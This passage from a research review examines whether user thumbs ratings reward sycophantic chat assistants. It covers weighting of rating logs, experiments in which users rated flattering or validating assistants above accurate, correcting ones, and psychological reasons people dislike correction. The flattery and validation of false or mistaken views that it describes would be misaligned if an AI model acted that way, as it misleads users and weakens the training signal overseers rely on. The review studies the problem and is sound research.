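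Both teams tested their corrections on simulated feedback, and neither looked at agreement with false beliefs. Morandi and Viswanathan cite one commercial deployment in which a correction raised estimated quality from 34% to 83%. The 83% figure is a corrected estimate, so it can't confirm that the correction works.

### Asking a random sample

The missing information has to come from people who wouldn't otherwise have rated. The product can pick replies at random and ask the user for a thumbs up or down on each. Schnabel and colleagues give the formula that turns the answers into propensities:

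$$P(\text{rates}\mid\text{pleased})=\frac{P(\text{pleased}\mid\text{rated})\;P(\text{rates})}{P(\text{pleased})}.$$

The numerator of the propensity comes from the ordinary log. In the example, users rate 1.4% of correcting replies and 6 of every 14 ratings are positive, so 0.6% of correcting replies get a positive rating. The denominator is the share of people in the random sample who are pleased when asked. If that share is 60%, the propensity is 0.6% divided by 60%, or 1%, which is the correct value for the example.

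This is somewhat circular, because the 60% from the random sample is the number the weights were supposed to estimate. A company that only wants to know whether users like corrections less can learn that from the sample, and the log adds little. The weights become useful later, when the company wants to train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of ordinary ratings and has only a few thousand prompted ones.

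LaunchCast provides the classic precedent. Marlin and colleagues had each of their 5,400 users rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared the results with songs the same people had rated on their own. Four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. People who rated the same song in both settings mostly agreed with themselves, so the difference came largely from which songs they rated. (Some of it came from what they heard, since users could steer the station toward music they liked.)

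Schnabel and colleagues later used this dataset to test their weights. They estimated the propensities from about 2,700 of the random ratings and trained a recommender on the 300,000 self-chosen ones. The mean squared error on the remaining random ratings was 1.89 without the weights and 0.99 with them. This is a large gain from a small random sample, but songs are an easier case than chatbot replies because many people rate the same song, while almost every reply is unique.

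For the basic comparison, a company would need only about 370 answers for each kind of reply to estimate satisfaction to within five points. Because corrections are rare, it would do better to prompt users more often after replies that look like corrections. It would know how often it had prompted after each kind of reply, so it could adjust for the difference by dividing each answer's weight by that rate.

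Some people will dismiss the prompt, and they may be the annoyed ones. Marlin and colleagues had a similar problem, since they chose the songs at random but the participants had volunteered by clicking a link. Even so, prompting seems to help. Karaman (2020) found that asking customers for online reviews made extreme opinions less dominant and the ratings more representative. The company should still report how many people answered and check whether their conversations resemble those of the people who didn't.

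*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that weighted estimates remain biased when something the log doesn't record affects both a user's opinion and the decision to rate. It also proves that using random ratings only to tune the propensities doesn't remove this bias, and it proposes including those ratings in the training objective.

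Even a perfect random sample would show only what users as a whole think of a reply. If most people with a cold are pleased to hear that antibiotics will cure it, that false claim will still get high ratings. A later section covers how to remove this bias from the ratings themselves.

### Rare raters and heavy raters

Large weights make estimates unstable. In the worked example, one extra thumbs up on a correcting reply would raise the estimate from 60% to 70%, and chance alone would typically move it by about 24 points in either direction. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, a variant that Schnabel and colleagues also tested, roughly halves this chance error but adds a slight bias. A log 100 times as large would cut the error to a tenth. But a rating from someone who rates one reply in 10,000 gets a weight of 10,000, and weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who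 never rate.

The common fix is to cap the weights. Schnabel and colleagues' error bound supports this in principle, since treating very small propensities as larger than they are can reduce noise by more than it adds bias. Here, though, a cap would bring back the bias against correcting replies. With a cap of 50 in the worked example, the 6 thumbs up on correcting replies would stand for 300 users instead of 600, against 400 displeased ones. Estimated satisfaction with those replies would drop back to the uncorrected 43%, while the estimate for validating replies would stay at 60%.

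Heavy raters cause the opposite problem. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom roughly 400 reported how often they used the thumbs buttons. About 35% rated only sometimes, and 6% rated every time they used ChatGPT. People probably overstate how often they rate, since more than half claimed to do it at least about half the time. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) calls user research on these feedback tools scarce and names a survey of ChatGPT users as a notable exception.

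Even a few such people can dominate a log. If 5% of users rated every reply and everyone else rated one in 200, the 5% would supply 91% of the ratings. A reward model trained on that log would mostly learn their taste, including any stronger liking for praise than other people have. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) describes a similar problem in interaction logs generally, which overrepresent active and frequent users, and suggests giving infrequent users more weight.

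Weighting each rating by the inverse of that person's rating rate, or capping the number of ratings per person, would reduce the influence of frequent raters. Both methods require knowing which ratings came from the same person. Unlinking rated conversations from users, as Anthropic does, protects privacy but makes the correction impossible afterwards unless the company saves a weight or an anonymous code with each rating.

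### The rater's state of mind

The log doesn't record a user's mood, for example. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that paid annotators who work for long periods under strain, such as with disturbing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The annotators' recorded preferences would then partly reflect their own condition and not just the quality of the reply.

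In their basic model, a fraction *f* of judgements come from people in an altered state that raises the probability of preferring the validating reply by δ, so the average preference shifts by *f*δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. For groups of *n* raters whose judgements have correlation ρ, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide the number of raters by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. A thousand annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The same formula applies to a heavy rater, whose 200 ratings would count as about ten independent ratings at that correlation.

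This is still a hypothesis, because the published evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and nobody has measured the correlation among annotators who rank replies. If it is right, it may matter more for thumbs ratings, since users often open a chat because they are upset, while annotators get a mixture of tasks. Someone who has just had a fight with their partner and asks whether they were right is rating the reply when validation would be most welcome. The fraction *f* could be small across the whole log but very high in conversations about relationships.

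Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose two kinds of audit. One checks whether judgements drift within a working session, after a run of distressing prompts, or among many annotators at once. The hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

The other audit gives finished models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. It measures, among other things, how early a reply validates the user and how much it validates before suggesting anything else. If strained raters shaped the model, it should validate unusually strongly only on the distressing prompts, whereas general training for warmth should raise validation on all of them. But a company might also have designed its model to be especially comforting to distressed users, which would produce the same pattern as strained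 raters, so this test can't identify the cause.

For thumbs ratings, the natural check would be to compare how the same person rates validating and correcting replies when they are calm and when they are upset. The company would have to request those ratings at random, because an upset user may also be more likely to click. It would also have to compare conversations on the same topic, because some topics, such as marriage, tend to upset people more than others.

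## Experiments that vary how much the assistant agrees

Experiments avoid two of the problems that make rating logs hard to interpret. Researchers randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable assistant, so the groups should be alike in other respects. They also ask everyone for a rating, so the results don't depend on who chooses to give one. Experiments are somewhat less realistic, though. Most participants are Americans recruited online for pay, their conversations are often short, and they answer survey questions instead of clicking a thumb.

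### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used written instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini different personas. They instructed the objective persona to judge claims on their merits, point out flawed reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, while staying respectful. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to say that the user was wrong. For comparison, some participants used the model without persona instructions.

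Before involving any participants, Naveed and Fain tested how well each version of the model resisted pressure to change its answers. The model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and a simulated user then kept arguing for a different answer. The objective persona still had the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. Every version scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the personas differed in how easily they changed their answers rather than in their knowledge.

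In the main user study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one version. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their view and how satisfied they were. The last two columns of this table show how far each version scored above the objective persona, after adjusting for the topic and participants' initial views:

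| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accepts the user's framing of a situation | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 50% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants clearly liked the objective persona less than the default and trusted it about half a point less. The other two personas were more sycophantic than the default, but neither scored significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust, and both scored slightly lower on satisfaction.

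The study could have missed a small benefit from extra sycophancy. The margins of error in the comparisons with the objective persona were about a quarter of a point or more, and the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The default also matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of opinion questions where an impartial model would do so half the time.

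If this pattern holds more widely, a company would get lower ratings for making its default model more objective, but wouldn't necessarily get higher ratings for making it more sycophantic. Earlier training may already have made default models so agreeable that further agreement would raise ratings only a little.

The accuracy figures come from the benchmark, not from the conversations that people rated. The policy questions also have no correct answers, so participants were rating an assistant that challenged their opinions rather than one that corrected their mistakes. Naveed and Fain therefore don't conclude that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The challenges did unsettle some people. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default, although the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance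 after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Another 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them using feedback from one version of the assistant. People who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The email study would have been a good setting for learning how people rate criticism of their own work, but Naveed and Fain collected ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only in the policy study.

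### Ratings from people who were in the wrong

The first evidence that people favor agreement came from annotators. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyzed existing comparisons between replies and found that matching the user's views helped predict which reply annotators preferred. The matching replies may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't capture.

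Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, dealt with this problem by randomly assigning who received agreement. Their three preregistered experiments, published in *Science*, involved 2,405 people. Two used conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In all four conflicts chosen, readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer, without knowing the verdict, and read a reply that either defended the writer's actions or sided with the readers.

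In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined conflict, reply style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
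|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality, even though those replies made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

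The imagined conflicts come close to the comparison needed to test whether thumbs ratings reward validation over correction, because comparable people rated different replies to the same mistaken judgement. Their main weakness is that who was mistaken was decided by Reddit users, whose norms may not be everyone's. In the live chat, the model had only the participant's side of the story, and some participants may have been in the right. The live chat was more realistic, though, because participants had a personal stake in the answer and the sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

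The second experiment also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. They rated the same replies 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought a person had written them. But this belief did not significantly change how strongly the sycophantic reply affected their judgement of the conflict.

It isn't obvious how half a point on a survey scale would show up in thumbs ratings. For a rough conversion, suppose that satisfaction follows a bell curve, that everyone rates, and that people click thumbs up whenever their satisfaction exceeds some threshold. If a share *p* of users would give the disapproving reply a thumbs up, the share for the sycophantic reply is

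$$p'=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+d\bigr),$$

where *d* is the difference in average satisfaction, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value.

In the live chat, the confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the 0.46-point difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If 80% of users gave the disapproving reply a thumbs up, a difference that size would mean about 88% did so for the sycophantic reply; if 95% did, the figure would rise to about 98%. The difference in a real product's logs could be larger or smaller, because users who have just been corrected may be more or less likely to leave a rating.

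### Liking validation or disliking disapproval

Cheng and colleagues compared validation with disapproval and did not include a neutral reply. They report that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Their results could therefore mean that people enjoy validation, dislike disapproval, or both. The policy discussions seem to support the second explanation, since people rated the objective persona lower but didn't rate extra agreement higher.

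*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also found that people like validation. The researchers built a neutral assistant by having GPT-4o draft each reply, then removing any validating language in a second pass. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking the user's side or opposing it. The sycophantic assistant ran on the same model but actively supported the user's views.

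In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of these assistants. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated it higher for recognizing their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations), for understanding and care (0.54) and for giving them confidence about what to do next (0.39). They didn't rate its practical advice significantly higher. A thumbs rating would combine these judgements into one click, so an assistant could get more thumbs up without giving advice that users consider more useful.

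The preference also persisted with repeated use. In a trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers built the topics around questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. Participants consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful and more understanding than either the neutral one or a third version that challenged their views. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

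Finally, 500 people tried all three assistants without being told which was which, exchanging three messages with each, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Neither the order in which people tried the assistants nor the topic they had chosen made a difference.

These results may be compatible with the finding that the sycophantic personas scored no higher than the default, because the neutral assistant that Ibrahim and colleagues built was much less validating than an ordinary chat model. When Naveed and Fain tested their default model on thousands of advice requests and other personal messages, it validated the user in 78% of its replies. Together, the experiments suggest that ratings rise as an assistant becomes more validating, then level off near the amount of validation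 that default models already provide. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and one dealt with personal problems while the other dealt with policy.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't determine whether participants' views were right, so their experiments measure a preference for validation in general rather than for sycophancy specifically.

### The correction or its tone

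People might also dislike the way an assistant disagrees more than the disagreement itself. If so, a company could solve much of the problem by making corrections kinder. The experiment by Naveed and Fain can't settle this, because their personas differed in both respects. They instructed the objective persona to be brief and "skip unnecessary praise and filler", and the sycophantic personas to be warm. They acknowledge that either the disagreement or its delivery could explain the lower ratings.

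Other experiments separate agreement from tone better. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both the sycophantic and the disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. People preferred the sycophantic content, but style alone did not significantly affect their ratings of quality or trust, or their wish to return. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed the model to be critical but polite in the disapproving replies. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants identical instructions on tone, and the sycophantic version still did better.

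In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people talked with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They consistently preferred chatbots that validated their political views to ones that challenged them. The last experiment separated validation from information by having some of the validating and challenging chatbots supply facts while others simply agreed or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

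The effects on attitudes were modest. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that sycophantic chatbots raised certainty by about four percentage points and extremity by about three. The finding about enjoyment matters more for ratings. It suggests that people enjoy being told they are right even when the chatbot gives them no new reason to believe it. As with the policy discussions, though, these topics involve values as well as facts, so a challenge to someone's position isn't necessarily a correction.

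Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the assistant was also very friendly, because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Naveed and Fain also cite studies in which more agreement didn't reliably increase trust.

Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. Sycophantic replies led to more trust in the adviser's integrity, but a warm style reduced that advantage by 0.57 points, nearly all of it. The estimate was only just statistically significant, and they found no such effect on quality ratings or on whether people wanted to return. A company that relied on thumbs ratings might therefore not notice that warmth was reducing trust.

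On balance, people seem to care whether an assistant agrees with them even when its tone stays the same. It is less clear how much kinder wording would help. The warm and neutral styles differed in how human they sounded, not in how bluntly they disagreed, and none of these experiments compares a blunt and a gentle version of the same accurate correction.

### When the correct answer was known

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with answers that can be checked, unlike the conflicts and political topics in the experiments above, so it is closer to the case of antibiotics and colds. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to find the four errors planted in each of two short programs. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other.

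The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, so that any misconceptions would come up in the conversation. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot tended to endorse them, while the corrective one tended to put them right. When students had no misconceptions, the two chatbots were designed to behave alike.

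Bo and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that students made to each program. The average was 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% was too small to distinguish from no improvement. Yet the students didn't rate the chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and for keeping them engaged, and they thought their programs had improved more with it. These three differences are weak evidence, because none would remain significant after a strict adjustment for the survey's eight questions.

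This is the clearest case in which correcting people didn't lower their ratings. One possible reason is that the students wanted their programs to work and could see that the corrections were useful. Another is that the corrective chatbot was friendly. In the paper's illustration, it says "Great idea" before addressing a misconception.

But the experiment was small. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a preference like the one in the live chats about personal conflicts. Even if the ratings really were equal, that would be a problem for anyone using them as a training signal, because the chatbot that helped far more did not get clearly higher ratings for helpfulness.

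One student's experience shows how a correction can lower a rating. The student believed that a program wasn't overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to work on new ones. The corrective chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because they still thought the chatbot was wrong.

Most students didn't recognize the sycophancy. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five mentioned only things like formatting or depth of explanation. Some who had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. People can recognize sycophancy in other settings. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones.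 But those participants were answering questions about sycophancy, and the conversations were about personal and moral matters. A novice debugging a program may not know enough to see that the chatbot is endorsing a mistake.

### What people say they want

People say they value the truth when asked directly. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 survey by Coelho and Hale in which people from several countries described what they wanted from AI and mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

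Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people ask for and what they reward. They asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem. People cared much less about understanding and praise from an AI than from someone close to them, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. But in the later experiments, other participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher for understanding and praise, and most of those given a choice picked it. When explaining their choice, they were especially likely to say it understood them best.

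Complaints about sycophancy are also common online. Noshin and colleagues searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users were irritated that answers kept opening by praising their question. Others proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and found that it didn't. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making the model less agreeable. Some users had moved to competing products.

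Opinion on the forum was mixed, however. The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behavior and 10% expressed positive ones. Some of the positive comments came from people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, who found the validation helpful. These percentages are rough, because the researchers counted emotional words instead of classifying each comment by hand. They also don't measure how most users feel, because the researchers searched only for discussions of sycophancy.

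The complaints and the high ratings for validation may come from different people. Users may also object mainly to obvious flattery, such as being told that an ordinary question is brilliant, but accept agreement that sounds reasonable. One student in the debugging experiment said he would "rather have the chatbot be rude" because agreement made him suspicious, but the group as a whole rated the sycophantic chatbot about as highly as the corrective one.

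Another explanation is that people want the truth and think they are getting it. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered chatbots that validated their political views unbiased and chatbots that challenged them highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who mistakes agreement for objectivity can sincerely ask for the truth and still rate the misleading reply higher.

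Some people do seem to recognize the difference. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose an assistant, 45% chose the neutral or challenging one over the sycophantic one. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

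## Why people rate correction lower

A user might mark down a correction because they dislike being contradicted or because they believe the correction is wrong. Someone who expects antibiotics to cure a cold could click thumbs down for either reason, and the log would look the same. Adding proof that the correction is right should persuade a user who doubted it, but may not sway one who resents being corrected.

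Psychologists studied reactions to unwelcome information long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments involve essays, colleagues' reviews or prize draws, so they suggest possible reasons for low ratings but don't measure how much each reason contributes.

### Finding fault with unwelcome arguments

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one supporting the reader's view and one contradicting it. Both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing, even though both studies came with criticisms and rebuttals.

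Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that reading an argument automatically brings to mind what the reader already believes. In their account, the reader moves on if the argument fits those beliefs, but if it conflicts with them, the reader searches their memory for material that would undermine it. Whatever they find lowers their opinion of the argument. For example, a user who is told that antibiotics don't work on viruses might remember taking some last winter and feeling better two days later. The same user would have no reason to look for a counterexample if told that antibiotics are a smart plan.

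Edwards and Smith asked 54 students to rate the strength of 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues such as abortion and hitting children. The students had stated their opinions on the issues several weeks earlier. On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated opposing arguments about half as strong as arguments that supported their view. They also took longer to read the opposing arguments on those five issues. When they later listed their thoughts, they wrote more rebuttals to arguments whose conclusions they opposed. Ratings and reading times did not differ significantly on the other two issues, blood alcohol checks and the execution of minors.

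Students were told to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true, so honest doubt doesn't easily explain the result. Someone who is sure a conclusion is false has good reason to reject it, but no reason to think it follows less well from its premise. Perhaps some students confused the two judgements, although the instructions stressed the difference.

Even so, the bias doesn't have to come from hurt feelings, because people would also search their memory for counterexamples to check any surprising claim. Edwards and Smith deliberately left motivation out of their model, but they did find that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias.

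Being well informed doesn't seem to make people more open to correction. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* found that people argued against political arguments that contradicted their views and uncritically accepted those that supported them. Their attitudes hardened as a result, especially if they were politically sophisticated or had strong views to begin with.

Later research has given less support to the best-known finding of the 1979 study, that reading mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people evaluated essays, and polarization when people reported changes in their own attitudes to capital punishment. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that real shifts from a moderate position to an extreme one were infrequent. Some apparent polarization came from neutral people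 adopting a moderate view. After three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) concluded that backlash, in which people move away from the evidence they are shown, is much rarer than commonly supposed.

These findings don't refute the explanation, because ratings depend on how people evaluate a reply, not on whether their attitudes polarize. They do suggest that a thumbs down is poor evidence that a correction failed to persuade. A user might cancel the request for antibiotics and still think the reply was badly argued.

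If corrections get lower ratings because users look for faults in them, the lowest ratings should come from users who hold firm views and have counterexamples ready. A correction that addresses the likely counterexample should do better than a bare one. For example, a reply to someone who believes pills cured their cold last winter could mention that colds clear up by themselves, so the pills would have seemed to work whatever was in them.

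### Preferring agreeable information

People also avoid some unwelcome information before they can find fault with it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with almost 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose articles from a list. Half the articles supported their opinion or decision, and half did not.

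The average preference for supportive information was 0.36 standard deviations. Under the conversion Hart and colleagues used for either-or choices, about 66% of people would pick the supportive article. One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, said in a University of Illinois News Bureau release that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

The average hides large differences between situations. In the table, a positive number means that people preferred information that agreed with them:

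| Situation | Preference in this situation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The issue touches lasting values | 0.51 | 0.24 when it doesn't |
| People are confident in their view | 0.23 | 0.45 when confidence is low |
| People have just received support for their view | 0.16 | 0.38 with neither support nor challenge |
| The issue has consequences for them | 0.39 | 0.35 when it doesn't |
| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 0.38 when both are equally useful |

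The preference reverses in the last row, where opposing information was more useful and about two people in three would have chosen it. This figure comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, which had tasks such as preparing for a debate, where knowing the other side's arguments clearly helps.

People don't necessarily welcome correction when they have something at stake. Issues with real consequences, such as smoking or choosing a career, produced about as much bias as issues without them. People seem more open to unwelcome information when it helps with the task at hand. That fits the finding that students debugging programs didn't rate the corrective chatbot lower. It also suggests that someone with a cold may not welcome medical facts just because their health is involved.

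A reply might soften a correction by first affirming something the user got right. The evidence for this, in the row on earlier support, is weak because only 19 groups received such support and the difference was not significant under the more conservative of the two statistical models.

These studies also differ from thumbs ratings. Hart and colleagues measured what people chose to read and excluded studies of how much people liked material they had already seen, whereas chat users rate replies they have already read. Most participants were university students, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. The most likely lesson for ratings is that the penalty for correction should vary a lot by subject, and be greater for a question about raising children than for one about a spreadsheet formula.

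### Criticism as a threat to self-image

Some beliefs support a person's sense of who they are. Cohen and colleagues' *When Beliefs Yield* suggests that people who favor capital punishment may cling to the belief that it deters crime partly because it reinforces their identity as conservatives. Giving up the belief would mean losing a source of esteem, so they judge the evidence defensively.

Criticism of someone's own work is a more direct threat. Green, Gino and Staats (2016), in *Shopping for Confirmation*, studied about 250 employees of a food processing company who reviewed themselves and one another each year. Employees were more likely to drop a working relationship with a colleague whose review was harsher than their own self-review. Gino wrote in *Harvard Business Review*, as quoted by Roberto (2016), that a review one point lower on a seven-point scale made dropping the relationship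 44% more likely. Employees who could not avoid a critical colleague looked for new contacts elsewhere, and their performance fell over the following year.

In a laboratory study, 305 students wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. Each then received a partner's review that rated the story two points higher or two points lower than the student had. Afterwards, 70.1% of the students with the flattering review wanted the partner's help in a trivia game, compared with 56.2% of those with the critical one. If the groups were of equal size, the true difference is plausibly between about 3 and 25 percentage points.

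Students who received the critical review felt more threatened, and that feeling statistically accounted for the whole difference in whether they sought advice. In a second laboratory study, people still avoided the critic when the other reviewer only matched their self-rating, so they weren't only seeking inflated praise. People who first had a chance to affirm their own worth didn't find the criticism threatening and kept their relationship with the critic.

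The feedback research is best treated as provisional until another team repeats it, even though the blog posts that prompted Harvard's investigation of Gino concerned other papers. Harvard stripped her of tenure and dismissed her after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, which she has denied, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025).

If people rate correction lower because it threatens their self-image, the penalty should be largest when a reply corrects the user's writing, plans or conduct, and small when it corrects a fact such as the capital of Australia. But people can take pride in almost anything, including their knowledge of facts, so factual corrections may sometimes be penalized heavily too.

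William Swann, the psychologist who developed self-verification theory in the early 1980s, argued instead that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-image makes the world predictable. Someone who considers themselves a poor writer may therefore prefer a reader who agrees. In experiments by Swann and colleagues, people with negative views of themselves judged unfavorable feedback more accurate than favorable feedback, although the unfavorable feedback also made them feel worse.

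According to the theory, people want criticism that matches their self-image, so the criticism they want is accurate if their self-image is. A user who submits an essay and says the ending is weak might reward a reply that agrees and distrust one that calls the ending superb. A user who thinks the ending is superb would do the opposite. Praise should therefore sometimes get lower ratings than criticism, mostly from users who already doubt their work. The rating also depends on whether the user is reporting how accurate the reply was or how it felt, because a single thumb can't convey both of the reactions that Swann observed.

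Experience may also change the pattern. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) found that experts seek out negative feedback and respond to it. This contrasts with the politically sophisticated people who argued hardest against opposing views. One possible reason is that experts often want to improve and criticism helps them do it, whereas an opponent's argument about immigration doesn't help anyone get better at anything. A professional programmer might therefore rate a correction higher than a beginner would.

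### Disliking the bearer of bad news

A correction is often also bad news. The user with the cold learns both that they were wrong and that no pill will cure them by the weekend. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found that bad news alone can make people dislike whoever delivers it.

In one of their 11 experiments, participants liked the person who told them the result of a random drawing less when the result was bad, although that person had no influence over it. As The Psychologist points out, disliking a critic can be reasonable because the critic may be biased, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who only passes on a result. The effect didn't extend to bystanders, and it was distinct from the effect of people hearing something they disagree with.

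John and colleagues think people dislike a messenger who brings bad news because they try to make sense of chance events and blame whoever is nearest. People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Those who disliked the messenger also tended to believe the messenger had bad motives, and the dislike weakened when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well.

A chat model that corrects someone makes the judgement it delivers, and users know it could be mistaken, so it is not quite an innocent messenger. It comes closest to being one when it reports a fact that the user accepts immediately, such as that a visa deadline passed yesterday. If dislike of whoever delivers bad news affects thumbs ratings, this reply should lose approval even though it contradicts no belief and criticizes nothing the user did. Adding a sentence that makes a helpful intention obvious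 should recover some of that approval.

The 11 experiments come from a single team, and independent replications are hard to find. The experiments measured how likeable a person seemed, so it is unclear whether people assign motives to a chat model in the same way, or whether they would express their dislike by giving a reply a thumbs-down.

### Why an unbiased user might do the same

Corrections could get lower ratings even without these biases. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed why in a 2006 economic model of the news. Readers often can't check a report themselves, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy then has a reason to slant its reports toward its readers' beliefs. The same reasoning applies to users judging a chat assistant.

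Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim. They think the assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. An assistant can agree with the user in two ways. Either the claim is true and the assistant gets it right, or the claim is false and the assistant gets it wrong. If *p* is the user's confidence and *a* is the assistant's accuracy, the probability of agreement is

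$$P(\text{agrees})=pa+(1-p)(1-a).$$

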